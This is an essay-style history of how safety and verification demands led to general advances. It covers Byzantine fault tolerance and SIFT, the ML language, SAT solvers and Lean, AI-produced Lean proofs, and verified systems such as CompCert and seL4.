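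The argument extends to any number of faults. If $3m$ computers are divided into three groups of $m$ and every computer in one group is faulty, the groups are in the same position as S, P and Q, and no procedure can guarantee agreement. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that $3m+1$ computers are both necessary and sufficient. Tolerating one fault takes four computers and tolerating two takes seven, more than the three and five needed for a simple majority of working computers. If the computers sign their messages in a way the others cannot forge, $2m+1$ are enough, because Q can no longer misreport what S sent.

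### Who used the results

At first only LCF's users could run ML. Luca Cardelli, a graduate student at Edinburgh, then wrote a compiler that worked without LCF, and people began to use ML for ordinary programming. In *Memories*, Paulson recalls that Milner began to standardise the language because he feared it would split into dialects, as Lisp had. It split anyway when a French group lost a series of arguments, mostly about syntax, and developed its own version, which became OCaml.

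MacQueen and colleagues say that Standard ML influenced Haskell, F# and Scala, and that ML's polymorphism influenced many mainstream languages, where it is usually called generics. MacQueen and Harper helped design Standard ML, so they have some reason to rate its influence highly, and generics had other sources too. In 1982 Damas and Milner were already comparing ML's types with the generic types of Ada, a language designed for the US Department of Defense. But there is little doubt that ML was a general advance, since most people who write OCaml, Scala or Rust (which also infers types) are not using them to prove theorems.

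The agreement problem became widely known as the Byzantine generals problem, after the 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. The paper describes generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Lamport thought the problem was important and believed that a story would attract attention to it. He first made the generals Albanian, but changed their nationality after a colleague pointed out that some Albanians might read the paper.

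Distributed databases keep copies of the same data on several computers, which have to agree on the order of changes. Many of them, including Google's Spanner, rely on Paxos, an algorithm that Lamport published in *The Part-Time Parliament*. Paxos assumes that a faulty computer may stop but will not send conflicting reports, so it doesn't need the four-computer exchange. It also came from a different project. In the late 1980s, the builders of a file system made a claim about its reliability that Lamport thought impossible, and he discovered Paxos while trying to prove them wrong. Databases and SIFT mainly share the problem of reaching agreement, and Lamport thinks the 1980 paper contains the first precise statement of that problem.

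Blockchains are closer to SIFT. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by computers whose owners don't trust one another, and an owner might profit by sending different versions to different people. *The Byzantine Generals, malice as a model*, an online summary of the 1982 paper, describes every blockchain agreement algorithm as working within that paper's model of faults. That is broadly true, but the solutions differ. Some blockchains need honest participants to hold more than two-thirds of the voting power, as the theorem would suggest, while Bitcoin needs them to hold most of the computing power.

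The people who use these systems need protection from faulty or dishonest participants, even though they don't need it to fly an aircraft. The Byzantine result therefore spread mostly to people with a demand similar to the original one, unlike ML, which people adopted simply because they found it convenient.

### What became of SIFT

SRI had told the research community that a proof of SIFT's fault tolerance ran all the way from the most abstract specification to the program. In July 1983 about twenty researchers and developers, including both advocates and sceptics of formal verification, met in Atlanta to examine the work. NASA published their findings, which were much less flattering:

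- According to the panel's comments, SRI had verified only a small section of the abstract specifications of the operating system's routines.
- The proof dealt with whether SIFT computed the right outputs. It did not cover timing or the probability of failure, so it could not establish the $10^{-9}$ target.
- It assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct.
- SRI had made little progress on the parts in assembly language, which were about a fifth of the operating software. The rest of the code it considered was a cleaned-up version, and the delivered computer ran something different.

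The panel agreed that SRI's claims had been "strongly misleading." SRI answered that the project was meant to advance verification, not to prove SIFT correct. It added that the work had exposed four faults in the design, and that even with hindsight it could not think of a test that would have found them. Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz (1987) later reported further proofs, including some that linked the design to assumptions in the reliability model.

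The computer did not enter airline service. Goldberg and colleagues describe a difficult integration that ended with five weeks of intensive work by a special team, after which SRI delivered SIFT to a NASA laboratory. The project had no effort left for its planned tests, which would have injected faults and observed the response. *Measurement of SIFT operating system overhead* found that the operating system took well over half of the available processing time, even after improvements. The agreement theorem was just as useful despite these problems, because its proof doesn't depend on SIFT's code.

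Aerospace engineers were slow to learn from the theorem. In 1997, according to Lamport's note on the 1980 paper, a former Boeing employee told him that the people who built the company's passenger aircraft had known about Byzantine faults since 1986, but that those working on its military aircraft and on the space station still did not understand the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, adds that the designers of the Boeing 777's flight controls discovered the problem late, when their data network no longer had room for the full exchange, so they used a method similar to signed messages.

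On 14 June 2020, an Airbus A330 lost all three primary flight-control computers as it landed at Taipei. ASN, an aviation safety database, reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' findings. Each computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel, and shut down if their results differed too much. At touchdown, the first computer's two channels were out of sync while the pilot was moving the pedals, so they calculated different rudder orders. That computer shut down, and the second and third took over in turn and also failed. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway, with all 87 people on board safe.

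Daniels (2022) argues in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* that this was an instance of the Byzantine generals problem and that Lamport's solution would have prevented it. Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, also calls it a Byzantine failure. He expects the recommended fixes to make a repeat less likely without removing the cause, and he mentions an earlier case on an A330 that nobody had recognised as Byzantine. In their findings, the investigators mention only timing and a monitoring threshold. Closer synchronisation might also have prevented the incident, so it doesn't prove that the aircraft needed SIFT's procedure. It does suggest that an industry's demand can produce a general result that the industry then uses only inconsistently.

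### Were the demands necessary?

The documentary evidence that the demand came first is clearer for SIFT than for ML. NASA sponsored the SIFT research from 1972, and SRI's preliminary study that year already included a reliability requirement. In his 1978 paper, Milner describes his aim as largely practical and complains about the time programmers lose to obscure bugs in Lisp. The clearest statements that ML's types were meant to prevent faulty proofs come from a 1979 book on LCF and the 2020 history, both written after the language existed. The demand probably still came first, since ML began as LCF's control language.

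The demand also explains more of the result for SIFT than for Milner's type system. Milner added types to ISWIM to protect theorems, but he made them polymorphic to keep the flexibility of Lisp, and polymorphism is the feature that other languages copied. SIFT's engineers studied conflicting reports because their reliability target was too strict for them to dismiss such faults as unrealistic. Like the Admiralty's restrictions on the Menai bridge, the target led engineers to work on a problem they might otherwise have ignored.

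It is harder to say whether either advance would have come anyway. Much of the theory behind ML is older than LCF. The logician Haskell Curry described polymorphic types in 1934, and Max Newman published the first algorithm for finding types in 1943. In 1969 Curry and Roger Hindley each published a method based on solving equations, and Hindley proved that his method finds the most general type. MacQueen and colleagues say that Milner knew of none of this work when he invented his own version. In 1978 Milner credited Hindley and James Morris, whose thesis had posed the problem of letting one function accept different types in different calls.

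Milner added a rule for local definitions. The logicians had found types for one complete expression at a time, but programmers define a function once and use it in many places. Under Milner's rule, each use of a defined function can have a different type, while a function's parameter must keep the same type throughout the function's body. This made the method practical for programming, and Milner had a working system to put it in because of the demand for secure proofs. But only four years passed between Hindley's paper and the start of the Edinburgh project, and other people were working on polymorphism in programming languages. Someone would probably have combined Hindley's method with that work before long, so the demand may have brought the advance forward by a few years.

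Similar doubts apply to SIFT. Lamport says he discovered the problem of Byzantine faults independently before he joined SRI, and he doesn't know whether he or the SIFT team found it first. NASA's target was therefore not necessary for the discovery, but it may have mattered more for the solution, because SRI's statement of the problem was, in Lamport's words, "much simpler and more elegant" than his own. Robert Shostak, who was already on the project, found the four-computer procedure and proved the general impossibility result, and Marshall Pease extended the procedure to any number of faults.

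### The limits of case histories

Both histories support the claim that some safety or verification demands have led to general advances. They also record why people made their choices, which industry averages leave out, and they can correct popular stories. For example, many people credit Lamport with inventing the Byzantine agreement problem, but he says this is wrong.

Case histories depend heavily on accounts by the people who took part. The published accounts of SIFT's proof misled specialists in the field, and the problem came to light only because NASA paid for a review. A history based on SRI's papers alone would have wrongly described SIFT as a verified flight computer. Recollections written decades later have other weaknesses, and few projects get a hostile audit against which to check participants' accounts.

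Any estimate of how much time the demand saved is also a judgement, because there is no comparable Edinburgh project in which Milner wanted a convenient language but didn't care about preventing false theorems.

A fairer estimate of how often safety and verification demands lead to breakthroughs would start from the demands rather than from famous results. In 1975 NASA began two parallel computer projects with the same reliability objective. One became SIFT and the other became FTMP, a machine from the C. S. Draper Laboratory that emphasised hardware over software. The estimate would require studying FTMP as closely as SIFT, along with the other fault-tolerant computers of the period, including those now forgotten.

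## From hardware verification to AI mathematics: SAT solvers and proof assistants

Chip makers in the 1990s, like the builders of SIFT, could not run enough tests. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another can receive $2^{128}$ pairs of inputs, and engineers can try only a tiny fraction of them. A company also cannot easily repair a circuit after selling it.

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes got divisions slightly wrong. It gave 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a table in the division circuit lacked five entries. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. It then agreed to replace any faulty chip and took a $475 million charge, which gave chip makers a financial reason to pay for proofs that their circuits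 were correct.

### Turning a circuit into a formula

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and decides whether any choice of values makes the formula true. If one does, the solver returns it. Circuits can be written as such formulas because each wire carries either a 1 or a 0.

Engineers already had a method called model checking, which explores every state a circuit can reach. But the usual data structure for storing those states, the binary decision diagram or BDD, could outgrow a computer's memory. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu asked a narrower question, which was whether the circuit could go wrong within $k$ steps. They put this question to a SAT solver as a formula of roughly this form:

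$$I(s_0) \land T(s_0,s_1) \land \dots \land T(s_{k-1},s_k) \land \big(B(s_0) \lor \dots \lor B(s_k)\big)$$

Here $I(s_0)$ means that the circuit starts in a permitted state, $T$ means that it can move from one state to the next in one step, and $B$ means that a state is bad. $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or".

Suppose the circuit controls the traffic lights at a crossroads, and a state is bad if both roads have a green light. If the solver can make the formula true for $k = 10$, the values it returns describe a sequence of at most ten steps that leads to two green lights, and an engineer can replay it. If it can't, no failure is possible within ten steps, though one might still occur later. This method is called bounded model checking.

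### Learning from failed guesses

Real circuits produce formulas with many thousands of variables, so bounded model checking is only as good as the solver. Solvers work on a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause offers alternatives joined by "or", and $\neg$ means "not". A small example has five clauses:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&1.\ \neg a \lor \neg c \lor d \\
&2.\ \neg a \lor \neg c \lor \neg d \\
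&3.\ \neg a \lor c \lor e \\
&4.\ c \lor \neg e \\
&5.\ a \lor b
\end{aligned}
$$

A modern solver might proceed like this:

1. It guesses that $a$ is true and then that $b$ is true. Neither guess forces the value of any other variable.
2. It guesses that $c$ is true. Clause 1 now requires $d$ to be true, but clause 2 requires $d$ to be false.
3. It traces the conflict back to $a$ and $c$, and finds that $b$ had nothing to do with it. It adds a new clause, $\neg a \lor \neg c$, so that it never tries those two together again.
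4. It withdraws its guesses about $b$ and $c$ but keeps $a$. The new clause makes $c$ false. Clause 3 then requires $e$ to be true, and clause 4 requires it to be false.
5. This conflict follows from $a$ alone, so the solver adds the clause $\neg a$. With $a$ false, clause 5 makes $b$ true, and making $c$ true satisfies clause 4. The formula is satisfiable.

An older solver would have undone its guesses one at a time. After both values of $c$ had failed, it would have changed $b$ and tried $c$ again, although $b$ is irrelevant. With twenty irrelevant variables in place of $b$, it could have repeated the same failures $2^{20}$ times (about a million) before reconsidering $a$.

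In 1996, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah of the University of Michigan built GRASP, a solver based on this technique, conflict-driven clause learning. In 2001, a group at Princeton University published Chaff, which was 10 to 100 times faster than GRASP and other solvers on difficult problems. Solvers were spending most of their time looking for clauses with only one alternative left. Chaff reduces this work by watching just two alternatives in each clause and ignoring the clause until one of them becomes false. It also guesses values first for variables that have appeared in recent conflicts.

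### A rival source of demand

AI researchers also wanted better solvers. In *Planning as Satisfiability* (1992), Henry Kautz and Bart Selman used a SAT solver to make plans, such as the order in which a robot should stack blocks. Their formula has the same structure as the one for bounded model checking, with a goal in place of the bad state. Seven years later, Biere and colleagues listed planning among the existing uses of SAT.

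Clause learning also had more than one source. Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag reached a similar method through AI research on constraint problems in 1997, a year after GRASP. The Intel bug can't have prompted GRASP, at least not at the start, because Marques-Silva's 1995 doctoral thesis was already about satisfiability problems in switching circuits, and he must have begun it before the bug became public.

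Verification probably contributed more to the speed of solvers than to the ideas behind them. A planner usually needs only one plan that works, and Kautz and Selman got some of their best results from a solver that makes partly random changes until the formula is true. Such a solver can never show that a formula has no solution. Engineers checking a circuit hope to show that no solution exists, so they need solvers that can rule out every possibility. Verification also supplied large, difficult formulas for testing solvers. Chaff's developers presented it at a chip-design conference and tested it on problems that included formulas from processor verification. Without chip makers, AI researchers would probably still have developed fast clause-learning solvers, but some years later.

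People with no interest in verification now use these solvers routinely. Software installers such as conda use them to find compatible package versions. Mathematicians have used them to settle questions with too many cases to check by hand. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with $x^2 + y^2 = z^2$ all had the same colour. They used a solver to show that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, so only a program could check it.

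### Why de Moura built Lean

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, came to proof assistants through SAT solving. In *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, Gigante (2026) interviewed him about his career. De Moura learned SAT solving at SRI, the institute that had designed SIFT, and in 2006 Microsoft hired him to build Z3, an SMT solver. SMT solvers extend SAT solving to formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. To verify a program, engineers write down what each part should do, and a tool uses Z3 to check whether any input could make the program do something else.

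Z3 found many bugs this way but worked less well for proving whole programs correct. In his talk slides *Lean*, de Moura (2025) describes its proofs as brittle, because a small change to the code could stop Z3 from finding a proof it had found before. When that happened, engineers had little idea why. He started Lean in 2013 to combine automated tools like Z3 with proof assistants descended from Milner's LCF, in which a person directs the proof.

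De Moura therefore started from the problem of software verification, but he presented Lean early on as a platform for both software verification and formalised mathematics. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* says he was not trying to solve a problem in mathematics, which is fair about his motives but oversimplifies Lean's design. Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University who already worked on computer-checked mathematics, co-authored the first published description, *The Lean Theorem Prover (System Description)*, with de Moura, Kong and others. The paper gives the aim as bridging interactive and automated proving. The proofs could be about programs or prime numbers.

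### How mathematicians took it over

The 2015 version of Lean had perhaps thirty users. De Moura told Gigante that he was working on it alone at Microsoft, so he made it easy for users to extend. Mathematicians did so while building Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proofs. Mathlib grew from 40,000 lines in 2018 to more than a million in 2023, when its contributors moved it to a new version of Lean, and had passed two million by March 2026. About 50,000 of those lines are extensions to Lean itself.

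Mathematicians had wanted proof checkers long before Lean. Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath in the Netherlands in 1967, and Andrzej Trybulec began Mizar in Poland in 1973, both for mathematics. Neither became popular with working mathematicians, but they show that the idea of a proof checker did not depend on the need to verify software. De Moura credits Lean's success to its extensibility, its performance on large projects and his willingness to listen to users, none of which has much to do with where the original demand came from.

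Mathematicians also need verification, since a theorem doesn't count until somebody has proved it. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for a computer check of a theorem because he was not entirely sure of his proof, and volunteers completed the check in Lean in 2022. Lean's spread to mathematicians resembles that of Byzantine agreement, which spread mostly to people who shared the original need. AI companies are better examples of outside users, because many adopted Lean to make their models more capable.

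### How a checker trains a prover

A proof checker can help an AI system in two ways. One is to filter the system's attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of being right, 500 attempts would include at least one correct proof with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

Real attempts tend to share mistakes, so the gain is smaller. But without a checker, somebody would have to read all 500 proofs to find a correct one.

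The checker can also supply a reward for training. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned mostly this way. It treats a proof as a game in which each move is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$. One tactic splits this into separate goals for even and odd $n$. Lean either carries out the tactic and returns the remaining goals or reports an error. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

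In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need, and a search program uses both to decide which tactics to explore. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so training favours short proofs. It first learned from code and mathematical text and then from human proofs in Mathlib, but there were far too few of those proofs. DeepMind therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because Lean can still check proofs of a mistranslated problem. For the hardest questions, AlphaProof also generated variants of each question and trained on them before answering.

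At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof. It took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

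### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

Two years later, AI could produce Lean proofs on a scale that no group of people could match. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that one of Anthropic's internal models formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13.4 million lines. Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant for a related project. The model's proof follows the early literature, and he writes that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing", since nearly everyone already believed the theorem. He found it exciting because it suggested that computers would soon check new research as people produced it. By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to verify a paper.

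AI systems were also proving new theorems. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. The following month it released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. It later withdrew three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but three withdrawals are too few to compare papers with and without it. Code alone also guarantees little. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 38 of the results came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem.

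On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. He published no conventional paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people have ever written. A day later the people who develop and use Lean certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They answered four questions that Buzzard had published the week before:

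- *Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean?* Buzzard's example of a mistake is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude zero. It is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had checked the wording.
- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- *Does it prove that statement and not a similar one?* Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib and found them identical.
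- *Is the proof valid?* Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. This precaution was sensible because Lean's own core had contained a bug that could let through a false proof. Two of the other checkers come with proofs that they cannot do this, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version that also passed, at about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

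### Did checking produce the ability?

AlphaProof largely depended on Lean, which provided its most important training signal. Without a checker, it would have had no reliable way to distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones. But AlphaProof's success doesn't show that AI needed Lean to become good at mathematics.

The 2025 Olympiad is the best evidence that it did not. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits, whereas AlphaProof had needed days a year earlier. Systems that wrote formal proofs also did well, and de Moura told Gigante that one from ByteDance had reached gold. Lean was therefore one of at least two ways to reach this level. The ordinary-language systems may still have benefited from automatic checking, since developers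 train such models partly on problems whose answers a program can mark. Google also said it had trained its system on theorem-proving data, which may have included Lean proofs.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) separates the discovery of a proof from its verification unusually clearly. OpenAI reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the solution roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and that writing and verifying the Lean version took another 17 hours. The agents that found the proof ran on an unreleased model, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as significantly less capable, formalised it. The agents could run code, so they may have checked some steps in Lean while working on the solution.

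Less is public about how Alpöge and Claude used Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's announcement, which dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simpler problem, after which Claude suggested much of the argument. He mentions formalisation separately, as something he and Claude "also" did. Lean errors could still have exposed gaps along the way, and probably did in an argument this long. It is also not public how much of Claude's mathematical ability came from training on Lean proofs, so we can't tell from this proof whether checking produced that ability.

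Lean's role once the proof existed is much clearer. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could have read them, and Alpöge himself had not mastered all the mathematics involved. On the same day, another mathematician published Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, and mathematicians were still working through it days later. The Lean and Mathlib communities had certified Alpöge's far longer proof in a day because they only had to check the statement of the theorem and run the software, not read the argument.

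Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, shows what can happen when no proof checker is readily available. The proof, which Hales announced in 1998, relied on long computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then organised a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. Judging by this case, Lean may have prevented many years of doubt about the Riemann proof. Lean also now makes it worthwhile for AI systems to search for proofs that are too long for anyone to read.

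A proof can be accepted without being understood. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with AI's help, but the draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians usually value a proof for ideas they can use elsewhere, and a certificate does not provide those ideas. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that haste could cause lasting damage.

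If de Moura had never built Lean, mathematicians could have used other checkers. Hales's group used Isabelle and HOL Light. HOL Light is also connected to the Pentium bug, because its author, John Harrison, joined Intel in 1998 and used it to verify the arithmetic in the company's processors.

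## Verified compilers, kernels and cryptography measured against unverified ones

SRI's proof of SIFT assumed that the compiler worked correctly. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have used proof assistants to verify compilers, kernels and encryption code that have unverified alternatives, so anyone can compare their speeds.

Accounts of these systems often treat three different results as one. Some verified code is faster than competing code, some is about as fast but safer, and some is slower than the best unverified code but faster than anything else its users are allowed to run. Which result a measurement shows depends on the code used for comparison.

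### CompCert

CompCert is a compiler for C, a language common in aircraft and other embedded systems. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built it at INRIA, a French research institute. Compilers such as GCC, which is free and very widely used, rearrange programs to make them faster (optimisation), and a mistake in the rearranging can change what a program does. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives the theorem that excludes such mistakes:

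$$\forall S, C, B \notin \mathrm{Wrong}:\quad \mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C)\ \land\ S \Downarrow B\ \Rightarrow\ C \Downarrow B$$

Here $S$ is the source program, $C$ is the compiled code, and $S \Downarrow B$ means that running $S$ produces behaviour $B$. Wrong is the set of undefined behaviours, such as reading past the end of an array. So if the source program does nothing undefined and the compiler accepts it, the compiled code behaves as the source does. "Behaviour" covers inputs, outputs and whether the program ends, but not speed or memory use. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem.

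The 2009 version of CompCert translated programs in 14 passes. For each pass, Leroy's team proved that every step of the program before translation corresponds to steps of the translated program with the same inputs and outputs. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole sequence.

Register allocation is the compiler pass that assigns a program's temporary values to the processor's few registers. Two values that the program still needs at the same time must not share a register. The method for finding good assignments is hard to prove correct, but a finished assignment is easy to check. CompCert therefore uses unverified code to find an assignment and a verified checker to test it, and stops compiling if the check fails.

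According to the CompCert manual, about 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct. The proof does not cover some early simplification of the source text or the final assembly of the output into an executable file. Users must also trust the proof assistant, Coq (now called Rocq), and the mathematical descriptions of C and the processor.

Random testing gives some idea of what CompCert's proof achieved. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code, including early versions of CompCert, which had errors in its unproved front end. But after six years of processor time,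 Csmith had found no wrong code from the 2011 development version. CompCert had none of the optimisation bugs that Csmith found in all the other compilers.

The other compilers later caught up on this test. A run of a million random programs found no wrong code from GCC, Clang (another free compiler) or CompCert. Random programs cover only some of what people write, so this doesn't show that the three are equally reliable, but CompCert's measurable advantage has shrunk. Csmith, which involves no proofs, probably helped more people than CompCert did, because developers fixed many of the bugs it found in widely used compilers.

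Programs compiled with CompCert usually run slower than those compiled with GCC's optimisations turned on. GCC's main optimisation levels run from 0 (none) to 3. In Leroy's tests on 17 small programs, CompCert's code was more than twice as fast as GCC's at level 0, but 7 percent slower than at level 1 and 12 percent slower than at level 2. On a recent ARM processor, CompCert's code is about 10 percent slower than GCC's at level 1, according to the CompCert manual.

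Standard CompCert does not optimise loops, so it does worse on programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic. Researchers have since added some loop optimisations, with proofs. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) reports that, with these additions, one matrix program on a Kalray processor took 4 percent longer than the version compiled by GCC at optimisation level 2. A program that calculates correlations still took 89 percent longer. Monniaux (2023), in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, reports that programs on an ARM chip took an average of 10 percent more processor cycles than with GCC at level 2, with individual programs ranging from 23 percent fewer to 87 percent more.

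### Optimisation where the rules had prevented it

Airbus had a different baseline because it compiled flight-control software with optimisation turned off. The aviation standard DO-178B requires evidence about the machine code of the most critical programs as well as the source. Airbus builds these programs from a library of standard blocks, such as filters. Without optimisation, the compiler turns each block into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers can verify these patterns once, whereas optimised instructions could differ every time the block appeared.

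Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, compiled about 3,600 files, the equivalent of a whole flight-control program, with CompCert and with the usual compiler. A flight computer must finish every task on time, so they compared worst-case execution times, which are upper limits that a tool calculates from the machine code. CompCert lowered the average limit by 10.6 percent per task and made the code 13.8 percent smaller. The slowest files improved by only 3.8 percent, because many of them spent their time waiting for hardware.

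Most of the improvement came from keeping values in registers instead of writing each one to memory. This is an old technique, and Leroy describes CompCert's methods in general as textbook technology from the early 1990s. GCC at optimisation level 1 would probably have produced even faster code. The proof provided an argument for turning optimisation on at all, and Airbus was still working out how to present that argument to regulators when the study appeared.

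Nuclear engineers have used CompCert for similar reasons. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, says on its page *Formally verified compilation* that the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified the compiler for a nuclear project in 2017. MTU reported a worst-case processor load about 28 percent lower than with its conventional compiler. AbsInt also says Airbus is deploying CompCert in undisclosed projects in Toulouse.

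*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes an optimisation added to CompCert, a verified compiler. Framatome's reactor-protection software copies many small pieces of data, and CompCert compiled this copying badly. Berard and Kreckel's faster method merges neighbouring copies and uses wider instructions. To prove it correct, they had to change several parts of CompCert's mathematical model of memory, whereas an ordinary compiler team could have relied on testing. They also replaced the unproved code that had handled copying, so users have less to take on trust.

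CompCert made software faster for Airbus, MTU and Framatome, which all had safety demands. But programmers without such demands have little reason to switch to it from GCC.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does as little as possible and leaves jobs such as storing files to separate programs. Those programs communicate by sending messages through the kernel, so slow messages slow down the whole system. Builders of earlier security kernels had abandoned several of them, and speed was one thing that seL4's designers had to get right.

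They proved refinement, which means that the specification permits everything the C code can do. The abstract specification might require only that the kernel choose some program that is ready to run. A more detailed specification gives the rule for choosing, and the C code applies the rule using queues and pointers. For each pair of levels, the team defined which states correspond. They then proved that if an operation starts from corresponding states, any result at the lower level corresponds to a result that the higher level permits. In terms of possible behaviours:

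$$\text{C code} \subseteq \text{detailed specification} \subseteq \text{abstract specification}$$

If no behaviour in the abstract specification is a crash, the C code cannot crash either.

The first seL4 proof, summarised in *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes later proofs that the machine code matches the C code and that the kernel enforces access rights. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly to check code that the proofs assume is correct.

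Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that built the seL4 kernel, counts 200,000 lines of proof and 8,700 lines of C, of which it verified 7,500. That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C. Designing, writing, documenting and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the invention of new tools. The team attributed 11 of those years to the proof of seL4 itself and expected the proof of a similar kernel to take only 6. CompCert took about 3 person-years and has roughly 5 lines of proof for each line of compiler. It was easier to verify in one respect, because it is written in Coq's own language, which is simpler to reason about than C.

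The work exposed many errors. Testing had found 16 defects in seL4's C code, and the proof found another 144.

In the seL4 team's 2009 measurements on an ARM processor, sending a one-way message took 224 cycles in seL4 and 206 in OKL4, a commercial kernel from the same family whose developers had written this code path by hand in assembly language. seL4 was therefore about 9 percent slower, but much better verified. Its speed came from a special short code path for common messages, which the team verified only after the original proof.

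Boeing ran seL4 on an unmanned helicopter in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Professional hackers given access to one part of the helicopter's computer could not break out of that part. NIO, a Chinese electric car maker, has built part of its vehicle operating system on seL4. Like Byzantine agreement, seL4 has spread mostly among people who needed the guarantee it was designed to provide.

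### Generating the arithmetic of encryption

When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website usually agree on a secret key by calculating with whole numbers of about 255 bits. Most processors handle 64 bits at a time, so programmers split each number into pieces called limbs. The calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. For Curve25519, a popular system of this kind, the prime is $2^{255} - 19$, which makes a shortcut possible:

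$$a + 2^{255}\,b \equiv a + 19\,b \pmod{2^{255} - 19}$$

Because $2^{255}$ is 19 more than the prime, it leaves the same remainder as 19 when divided by the prime. A program can therefore multiply the high part of a number by 19 and add the product to the low part instead of dividing.

Experts used to write out the steps of cryptographic arithmetic by hand for each prime and type of processor. Verifying each version separately repeated the same work. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues) cites an earlier project in which multiplication for $2^{255} - 19$ needed 27 times as many annotations as for $2^{127} - 1$, although the method was the same.

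Their own system, Fiat Cryptography, starts from a short general program that they proved correct once in Coq. It generates code for a particular case as follows:

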